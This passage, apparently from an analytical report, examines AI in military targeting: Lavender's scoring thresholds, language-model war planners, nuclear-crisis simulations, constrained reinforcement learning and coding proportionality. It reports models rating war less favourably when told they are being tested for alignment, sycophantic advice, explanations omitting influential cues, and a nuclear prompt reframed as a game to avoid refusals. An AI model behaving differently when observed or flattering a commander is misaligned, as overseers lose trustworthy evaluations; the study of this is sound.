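Intelligence analysts supply the labels, usually by marking the files of people they already believe to be fighters. They have to decide whether "member of the armed group" covers a police officer on the group's payroll, a man who left years ago, or a fighter's brother who sometimes lends him a car. The program then looks for people who resemble the people in those files. If the marked files include ambulance drivers, other ambulance drivers will score high even though the program is working as designed.

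Training also requires examples of people who are not fighters. The most useful examples are suspects whom analysts have cleared, because they look like fighters in the data but aren't. Analysts lose these examples when they delete the files.

Developers choose the features, which are the facts about each person that the program may use, such as whom they call or how often they move house. Training determines how much each feature adds to the score. A high score means a person resembles the labeled fighters, but it doesn't show that the person is a lawful target today.

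A commander or the head of a targeting unit then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. Training can't determine the right threshold, because a lower one misses fewer fighters but flags more civilians, and whoever sets it is deciding how many wrong names to accept for each right one. Changing the threshold may take only seconds and require no programming, which is a good reason to log every change with the name of the person who ordered it.

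### Why a small error rate can spoil a list

In a hypothetical example, a program scores all 1,000,000 adults in a territory, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are combatants. At the chosen threshold, it flags 90 percent of the combatants, or 18,000 people, and 1 percent of the other 980,000 adults, or 9,800 people. About 35 percent of the 27,800 people on the resulting list are not combatants.

Noncombatant adults outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them puts thousands of wrong names on the list. The developers could still truthfully advertise 98.8 percent accuracy, since the program classifies 988,200 of the million adults correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would reach 98 percent. A reviewer should instead ask what share of the people on the list are combatants (the precision) and what share of all combatants are on the list (the recall).

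Moving the threshold changes both. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two use further invented rates.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14,000 (70%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 15,960 | 12% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 27,800 | 35% |
| Low | 19,400 (97%) | 39,200 (4%) | 58,600 | 67% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 30,800 names, of which 29,400 (about 95 percent) are wrong. The average error rate for the whole list understates the error rate among these added names. A staff that runs out of targets and lowers the threshold takes its next names from the worst part of the ranking.

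A program can also be less precise in a new place than where it was tested, even if its software and threshold stay the same. In a territory where only 0.5 percent of a million adults are combatants, the middle threshold would produce 4,500 right names and 9,950 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the list would be wrong.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly nominates buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender nominates people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the Israeli military's statements and from soldiers and officers who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously.

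*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the investigation with Local Call, and the AI Incident Database reproduces it. According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number depended on the threshold. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

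Lavender's reported error rate is 10 percent. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90 percent were correctly identified, and that the army then approved sweeping use of the system. Because the staff sampled only from the system's selections, the 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of selections that were correct. At the reported error rate, 3,700 names on the list at its peak would be wrong.

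The staff behind that estimate checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and a police force, so an affiliated person wasn't necessarily a fighter. This matters more than sampling error, which would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent if the sample had 300 names. The estimate also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. 3,700 people are fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If a lower threshold had added no militants but wrongly flagged three times as many people, still only about half a percent of residents, a quarter of the list would have been wrong.

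B. described spending about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. If half of the 9,800 people wrongly flagged in the invented example were women and all the combatants were men, a flawless check would remove 4,900 wrong names. It would not detect the 4,900 wrongly flagged men, who would make up 21 percent of the 22,900 names left on the list.

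The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian, which had seen the officers' testimony. The IDF denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

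A December 2024 Washington Post investigation drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them said that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Their account and a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 both agree with Abraham's sources and contradict the military's denial. In the lecture, the colonel who led an Israeli intelligence unit's AI center said of a system for finding "dangerous people", "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The evidence that the military had a scoring program is strong.

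How carefully people checked its output is less certain. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds. Two people said that a rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction was relaxed to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male. These accounts could all be true, since *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, notes that procedures are believed to differ across sectors and commanders. None of the accounts gives the number of strikes that followed each kind of check.

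The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew. A commander who doesn't know which findings came from an algorithm can't treat those findings with more caution.

Estimates of civilian presence were also flawed. A soldier told the Post that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts divided the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building got a green light and was passed on to a commander. Suppose 600 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there, but 200 of them are children without phones and half of the adults' phones have no power. Only 200 phones connect to the tower, so the program reports 20 percent occupancy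 and gives a green light, although the true figure is 60 percent. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly warned that tools based on cell towers could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that few or no civilians were present, and that power cuts made the data worse.

The military disputes the larger criticism too. It told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Its statement did not include error rates from before and after the tools were introduced. Neither side has published data that would let an outsider measure the tools' effect on accuracy.

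The evidence for an effect on the number of targets is better. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the new system generated 100 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. He argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. But in a cabinet exchange he relates, Prime Minister Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, so it is hard to know how much less the air force would have bombed without the software.

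People also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Abraham, citing two officers, reports that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF says it assesses each strike individually. If the officers are right, even a classifier that never misidentified anyone would have recommended strikes expected to kill up to that many civilians.

The dispute continued in 2026 with the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, in which the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

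### Language models as planners

The Israeli military has also used general-purpose commercial models. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) reported that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as before the week leading up to the attack of October 7, 2023. That figure doesn't measure how often the models were involved in choosing targets.

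A planning officer can give a language model a mission, a list of forces, a description of the terrain and any rules to follow, then ask for several courses of action. The model produces them in seconds, and the officer can ask for changes in plain language. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that COA-GPT, an early US Army planning system, used GPT-4 Turbo in this way. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so COA-GPT's results are weak evidence about current models, but the basic arrangement is the same.

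A language model can also assign weapons to targets. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, simulates defense against incoming threats such as missiles. At set intervals, a program writes a prompt with the positions and speeds of the threats and interceptors and the priority of the places to protect. A language model replies with a list that gives each interceptor a target. Between these decisions, a conventional guidance formula steers the interceptors.

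The usual method calculates a cost for each pairing of an interceptor with a target:

cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ × relative speed + w₃ × threat level + w₄ × importance to the mission

An algorithm then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider such hand-chosen weights brittle because the right weights depend on the scenario. They give their language model the same information without the weights. They report more consistent assignments and better prioritization in simulation, where they assumed that a central coordinator knew the full situation.

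Removing the weights also makes the system harder to review. A lawyer can object to a written weight that makes a target worth three civilians. A language model still trades one consideration against another, but the rate at which it does so isn't written down. The model may explain its choice, but *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers.

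### How the advice goes wrong

Language models sometimes invent missing details. If a briefing doesn't include a bridge's load limit, a model may write that the bridge carries 60 tons and then recommend sending tanks across it. Officers can catch this only if each factual statement cites a document they can open. A reviewer can also test for this by deleting a fact from a briefing and checking whether the plan mentions that it is missing.

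Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Performance fell severely in trials that removed between 20 and 80 percent of the tactical details, and missing information is normal in war. Large commercial models' recommendations mostly respected the law of war, but small models meant for devices in the field had violation rates approaching 70 percent. The scenarios deliberately contained dilemmas such as human shields and protected heritage sites, so the rate for routine recommendations could be much lower. Asking models to write out their reasoning first reduced violations.

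The same study found that performance dropped sharply under 4-bit quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its internal values less precisely. Approval of a large model running in a data center therefore shouldn't extend to a compressed version sent to the front.

Language models also tend to favor the user's existing view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed decisions with a chatbot across 30 domains. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A commander who writes "I think we should strike tonight, what do you think?" may therefore receive a one-sided selection of reasons, even if each is true.

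This doesn't necessarily change the decision. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations didn't differ. Neither experiment involved soldiers or targets. Models' tendency to lean toward what the user already thinks is well established, but how far it would sway a commander is unknown.

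Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a state had to decide how far to escalate, with options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The study varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

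Part of this variation arises because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness, but that makes answers more uniform without making them better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. An officer who asks a question once can't tell whether the next four answers would have agreed with the first.

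### Simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation mostly through imaginary nuclear crises. These differ greatly from choosing an artillery target, but they show how models choose between force and restraint. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share of any model, and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

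Payne (2026) found far more in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and there was a small chance that an accident would make an action more violent than the one chosen.

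Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95 percent of all games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

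Each model took part as a player 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so the three rates amount to 12, 11 and 9 out of 14. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, so they are not a good basis for choosing between these models. GPT-5.2 showed a much larger difference between games with and without deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a force that wants a model's advice under time pressure should test the model in those conditions.

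The units of measurement explain some of the gap between the two studies. Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and a game lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of the other turns, would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. This is still far below the rates Payne found, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the rules and the instructions.

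A third study also tested GPT-5.2, which makes the comparison easier. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
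| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a written scenario | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a superpower through a game of many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the final move when a launch wins without retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

No single number for how readily GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons could fit all three results. The situation and the instructions matter too much.

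The language used can also change a model's advice. In Touchent's scenario where the nuclear-armed side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English thus raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, though it did not mention war. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language. Testing a model in English therefore does not establish what it will advise officers who use it in another language.

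### Whether simulations predict real advice

Critics can reasonably object that a model playing a game isn't advising a government. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. If models also refused in real use, they would be safer than the launch rates suggest. Fixed options can also force a model to give an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

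Simulations can also make models look safer than they are. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The scenarios set each of five factors to low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

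Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. On average, this change happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, with no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian victims. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a test is recognizable as a test of values, its results may be more reassuring than the advice a model gives in ordinary use.

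So the rates from simulated crises could be too high or too low, and no available study compares them with advice given in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues also have no answers from human experts to the same questions, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is suited to comparing models with people because it gives models the same briefings and options that human participants had received in training simulations.

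The finding that advice changes with wording, language and repetition is more likely to carry over to real use, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the crisis is. Chupilkin's method could also help assess a targeting system that has no written weights. A reviewer could take one realistic proposal, vary the expected civilian harm, the value of the target and the quality of the evidence separately, and run every version many times without mentioning a test. The results would show roughly how much expected harm changes the recommendation from striking to waiting.

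## Putting limits on what the system may recommend

The Korean fire-support policy sometimes broke ammunition rules because the only penalty was a lower score. A reviewer who needs such violations ruled out or kept below a stated level should look for a constraint, which is a limit that a recommendation must respect regardless of the reward it would earn.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of imposing limits. Its framework, CONCORD, recommends plans for simulated air strikes and can also recommend standing down. A mission violates a limit if a crewed aircraft is lost, returns with less than 15 percent of its fuel or enters closed airspace.

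They begin with an invented example in which a planner faces one of two equally likely situations, A and B, and has the same three options in both.

| Option | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer the decision | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

The commander will tolerate violations in at most 5 percent of decisions. What the program recommends depends on how its developers write that down.

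### Penalties

If the penalty for a violation is fixed at 1 point, the risky plan is worth 0.4 on average, and the cautious plan is worth 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, so the program recommends the cautious plan in both situations. It does the same if the penalty is 2, 3 or 4 points. If the penalty is above 5 points, it defers in B. This calculation does not use the commander's 5 percent.

The penalty needed also depends on the rewards. If the cautious plan earned 2.0 instead of 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 17 points for the program to defer in B. A penalty tuned on minor targets could therefore be too small for important ones.

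Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty sets how heavily a requirement weighs against other objectives, but doesn't set the level the system must meet. Developers therefore have to find a penalty that meets the requirement by trial and error, and each trial can take a full training run. In one experiment, they needed seven runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a neural network's connections.

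Sometimes no penalty makes the program recommend the plan the commander would want. Suppose situation B offers one more plan, which earns 0.45 and violates a limit 4 percent of the time. It is the best single plan within the commander's limit, but the program recommends the cautious plan if the penalty is below 5 points and defers if it is above 5.

Penalties also make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Cutting a penalty from 6 points to 4 looks like routine tuning, whereas somebody has to explain raising a cap from 5 percent to 10 percent. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for mere preferences. Saving ammunition would be such a preference.

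### Rules checked beforehand

A program can check some limits before anyone carries out the plan. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explicit limits, which a computer can check with an exact formula, from implicit ones, such as the probability of a crash, which have no such formula.

In CONCORD, the planned route of the strike aircraft is known before takeoff, so the program can calculate whether the route crosses closed airspace and, if so, delete it from the options. This is called masking, and it gives an option zero probability however much reward it would earn. Bagci and colleagues trained one method with and without a mask. None of 6,000 test missions entered closed airspace with the mask, compared with 76 without it.

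The mask covers only what the plan fixes in advance. Escort aircraft may stray into closed airspace depending on how the mission unfolds, and no formula can predict whether every aircraft will survive.

### A cap on the average

For limits that depend on chance, the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost, and a budget for that cost, to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training then looks for the policy π that does the following:

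maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. In CONCORD, a mission costs 1 if it violates any limit and 0 otherwise, so C(π) is the expected fraction of missions that violate a limit. The budget is 0.05.

One common training method turns the cap on the violation rate into a penalty that adjusts automatically. After each batch of missions, the program raises the penalty if the violation rate was above the cap and lowers it if the rate was below. Developers set the cap, and the program searches for the penalty that achieves it.

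Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this kind of cap is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. That form usually includes a discount factor, which makes later violations count for less, so a reviewer should ask whether the developers discounted the cost. CONCORD avoids this problem because each mission is a single decision.

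Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in longer tasks, a cap on the expected total differs from a cap on the probability that anything goes wrong. A policy that breaks a limit ten times in 1 percent of its missions has the same expected total as one that breaks it once in 10 percent. They add that common methods generally don't guarantee that a policy stays within its limits during training. Breaking a limit in a simulator harms nobody, but it would matter if a system kept learning in service.

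In the two-situation example, with a 5 percent cap on the average violation rate, the program recommends the cautious plan in both A and B. The mean reward is 0.80 and the average violation rate is exactly 5 percent. But every violation happens in B, where the rate is 10 percent, and the absence of violations in A does not help a commander in B.

### A cap in every situation

If the 5 percent limit must hold for the plan chosen in each situation, the program cannot recommend the cautious plan in B and has to defer there. The mean reward then falls to 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3.

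The wording of the cap still matters. If the cap applies to the overall violation rate in B rather than to each plan, the program could recommend the cautious plan half the time and defer the other half. That would violate a limit in 5 percent of B decisions and raise the mean reward to 0.675, but a commander who received the cautious plan would still face a 10 percent risk of violating a limit.

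All this assumes known violation rates. In practice the program has to estimate them from trials, and it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan violates a limit no more than 5 percent of the time. A program that stops testing a plan after every early failure may never complete them. It then defers in A as well, although the cautious plan is perfectly safe there. Its mean reward is 0.30. Because it never violates a limit, its safety record is the same as it would be if no acceptable plan existed.

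### The CONCORD experiment

Bagci and colleagues compared seven training methods in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed wargame simulator. Each policy chose from 8,640 combinations of planning decisions, 2,304 of which amounted to standing down. Each method trained on 8,000 simulated missions, split evenly among five scenarios with different terrain and forces. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds (numbers that determine the chance events in a run), which produced three policies per method.

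A trained policy gives every plan a probability. The researchers tested each policy on 200 new variations of each scenario, first with its most probable plan, which a planning tool would show as its recommendation, and then with a plan drawn at random according to the probabilities. Each method therefore had 3,000 tests of each kind.

| Training method | Mean reward, recommended plans | Violations, recommended plans | Violations, sampled plans | Recommended plans deferred |
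|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.686 | 1,325 | 1,286 | 0% |
| Average cap, adjustable penalty | 0.581 | 12 | 174 | 27% |
| The same, with the airspace mask | 0.570 | 203 | 237 | 20% |
| Average cap, CPO | 0.497 | 50 | 153 | 55% |
| Average cap, FOCOPS | 0.500 | 12 | 87 | 47% |
| Cap on an upper estimate of the cost, ASCPO | 0.349 | 25 | 540 | 95% |
| Certified set | 0.574 | 16 | 19 | 26% |

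CPO, FOCOPS and ASCPO are published methods that differ mainly in how they update the policy. A rule that always stood down would earn 0.340 with no violations.

Of the 1,325 violations without a constraint, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace. The reward was misspecified because it had no term for closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly higher than the open routes that training found. The other 325 violations were losses of crewed aircraft, even though the reward included their survival. Losing one of six aircraft lowered the reward by about 0.06 points, while destroying all the targets added 0.40.

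The methods that capped the average violation rate mostly kept the rate for their recommended plans within 5 percent in each scenario, with serious exceptions. One CPO policy violated a limit in 3.4 percent of its tests, within the 5 percent allowed on average, but all 34 violations occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17 percent. A policy trained with the adjustable penalty and the airspace mask averaged 3.9 percent but reached 19.5 percent in one scenario. Another training run of each method stayed within 5 percent in every scenario, so a reviewer can't tell from the method alone whether a policy with an acceptable average has a high violation rate in one scenario.

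The certified-set method violated a limit in 16 of 3,000 recommended plans and 19 of 3,000 sampled ones. It violated limits in at most 3 percent of the tests in every scenario. Two of the average-cap methods did slightly better on recommended plans, with 12 violations each, but the certified set was clearly better on sampled plans. It also had the fewest violations during training, in about 4 percent of its missions.

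The researchers compared their own certified-set method with existing ones in one simulator, with three training runs per method. They trained every method on the same number of missions and kept the existing methods' published settings. However, the average-cap methods were still improving when training stopped, so more missions might narrow the gap.

### How the certified set works

The method places a filter between the policy and the user. Five classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the missions flown so far, estimate the probability that a plan will violate a limit. A plan enters the certified set only if it passes the airspace check and the highest of the five estimates is 5 percent or less. The last layer of the network sets the probability of all other plans to zero. Standing down is always in the set and is the only option there at the start of training.

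If the program flew only certified plans, it could not learn which of the others are safe. So it is allowed to try uncertified plans in a scenario as long as violations stay below about 5 percent of the missions flown there, or roughly one in 20.

During the last 2,000 missions, the program stops exploring and the classifiers stop changing, so predicted risks can be compared with actual outcomes. In one training run, 21 of 400 such missions in one scenario (5.3 percent) violated a limit. The program then lowered the highest predicted risk it would accept in that scenario from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. In the later test, 5 of 200 recommended plans in the same scenario (2.5 percent) violated a limit.

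Bagci and colleagues stress that "certified" means a plan has passed a learned screen, which is not a formal guarantee. The final thresholds are also specific to the five scenarios, so the program would have no checked threshold for a sixth.

### Why alternatives can be riskier

Planning tools often show several options, and a commander who dislikes the first will look at the others. In one scenario, a policy with an average cap recommended 200 plans, none of which violated a limit, but 63 of the 200 plans sampled from it did, mostly by entering closed airspace. This was partly because training had not finished, so the policy still gave some probability to plans it was trying out.

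Even the sampled rate can understate the risk of the alternatives. Suppose a policy gives 80 percent probability to a plan that never violates a limit and divides the rest among plans that each violate it 25 percent of the time. Its sampled violation rate is 5 percent, which just meets a 5 percent budget. But a user who rejects the first plan and picks any other faces a 25 percent risk of a violation.

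The certified set largely avoids this because each alternative must pass the same screen. Whatever method the developers use, a reviewer should ask for the violation rate of the second and third options as the user will see them.

### When the program stands down

In two of the five scenarios, the constrained methods rarely recommended an attack. Excluding ASCPO, which hardly learned anything, they recommended not going ahead in 23 of the 30 combinations of method, training run and scenario. Yet safe and effective plans existed in both scenarios. Unconstrained training found such a plan in three of its six attempts, after a period in which about two thirds of its missions violated a limit.

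The training records of the certified-set method show how it missed safe plans. In one scenario, two runs carried out 58 and 64 attacks while exploring, of which 55 and 54 violated a limit. The third run, under the same rules, came across a safe plan and then flew 397 attacks without a violation. So whether the finished program recommended attacking or standing down depended partly on what it happened to try early in training.

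A user who sees "stand down" needs to know whether the program's trials showed the alternatives to be too dangerous or were too few to certify any of them. More simulation can help only in the second case. Reports of violation rates must also give the share of missions deferred and the results of those that went ahead. ASCPO's recommended plans violated a limit in only 0.8 percent of tests, mainly because 95 percent of them were deferred. One certified plan went ahead in all 200 tests without violating a limit, but it never destroyed a target.

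CONCORD treats standing down as safe by definition, which is reasonable when the aircraft can stay on the ground. In fire support, holding fire may leave friendly infantry under attack. Developers who apply this design there would need to count that danger too, or the program would learn that holding fire is always safe.

### Limits that protect civilians

The three limits in CONCORD protect aircrew, fuel reserves and closed airspace. Neither these limits nor the reward takes civilians into account, so CONCORD would count a plan as a success if it met every limit and destroyed its target but killed everyone in the building next door. The violation rates are evidence of how well different training methods enforce a limit, but not of whether the recommended attacks would be lawful.

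Accounting for civilians would require changes to the simulator as well as the cost formula. The simulator would need to represent residents and the damage weapons do to them, and somebody would have to define a violation. The 5 percent level would also need rethinking. A commander might accept that one mission in 20 returns short of fuel, but the law of war allows no quota of attacks directed at hospitals. The law also judges each attack separately, so a cap on average civilian harm is the wrong kind of limit. A program could stay under the cap even if one strike in 20 caused excessive harm, as long as the other 19 caused none.

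Legal duties are easiest to turn into constraints when they already exist as lists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets US policy for managing "no-strike entities". A program can compare a proposed target with a list of these entities and delete any match, just as CONCORD deletes a forbidden route. It can apply bans on particular weapons in the same way.

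Areas around listed sites are harder to set limits for than the sites themselves. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) calls for "particular care" near the sites, and a developer would have to translate that phrase into a distance or a referral to a lawyer. The United States entered a reservation to this passage because, in its view, the duty to minimize harm comes from proportionality, not distinction. Allies that use the same list may therefore disagree about the legal basis of a rule they want to program.

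A list can also be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reported findings that US forces struck the school in Minab on the basis of outdated targeting data. If a database still records a school as a military building, a program that checks the database will not flag the building as protected.

Image recognition could identify some protected sites that are missing from a list. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a standard detection program that found the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Such a check should only remove targets, because most civilian buildings carry no emblem, and failing to find one is no evidence that a building may be attacked.

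### Whether proportionality can be coded

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, make a detailed case for programming the legal duties. They designed their model for autonomous devices, but a commander could also use one part of it as an adviser. The program lists the available attacks and removes those directed at protected people or objects. It then predicts the results of the rest and scores each for military advantage and civilian well-being. Each remaining attack must pass tests for proportionality, minimizing harm, compliance with weapons treaties and consistency with the commander's goals. If none passes, the program recommends no attack.

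Another of their tests covers Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A program can apply this rule fairly well because it only has to compare expected harm, not decide how much military advantage would justify a civilian death. But someone has to define "similar", and Zurek and colleagues' formula requires the two advantages to be equal. Calculated scores almost never are, so the test would rarely exclude a target unless developers treated scores within a set margin as equal.

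For proportionality, they propose a coefficient p. An attack passes if

expected military advantage ≤ p × expected civilian well-being

where civilian well-being falls as expected harm rises. As printed, this can't be right. With p equal to 1, an attack that scores 4 for advantage and 5 for civilian well-being passes. If the advantage rises to 6 and nothing changes for civilians, the attack fails, although the law makes harm easier to justify when the advantage is greater. A working version would require expected harm to be no greater than p times the expected advantage.

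The mistake supports their argument that legal tests should be written as explicit rules, even if other parts of the system learn from data, so that people can examine why an option passed and find errors like this one. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* combines neural networks with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. Such a partly learned model may capture more complicated judgments, but a lawyer would find it harder to check what it had learned.

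Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the formula leaves the harder problem of producing the scores. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but reasonable officers may disagree about whether to attack enemy commanders meeting in a museum full of art or a hotel with guests. The law accepts a range of reasonable answers in such cases, while a fixed p always gives the same one.

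Scores also tend to include what is easy to count. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) says the law requires attackers to consider indirect and delayed effects in advance, for example when a power cut stops the water supply and then disrupts a hospital. A score based on the number of people within the blast radius would rate a strike on an empty substation as perfect. Developers could add a model of the power grid, but they would need reliable data about the enemy's grid and about which hospitals have working generators.

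Supporters of numbers can reply that commanders put a value on civilian lives whether or not they write it down. US forces used to set non-combatant casualty cut-off values. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off, it needed approval from a higher level. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that without such a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what harm is acceptable. Critics fear that commanders will come to treat a cut-off as permission to kill any number of civilians below it.

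Both concerns are reasonable, and they justify only a limited use of a coded proportionality test. A high estimate of harm can block a recommendation or send it to a senior officer, but a low estimate should not clear one, because a person still has to judge whether the attack is proportionate. The force can check how often people reject recommendations that fell below the cut-off. If they almost never do, even for targets of little value, they are probably treating a low estimate as permission to attack.

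## What tests before use can and cannot show

Writing a limit into a system doesn't prove that the system stays within it. Trials can provide evidence that it does, but only if the tester decides beforehand what counts as an error, which cases to use and how many are enough.

### Defining the error and choosing the cases

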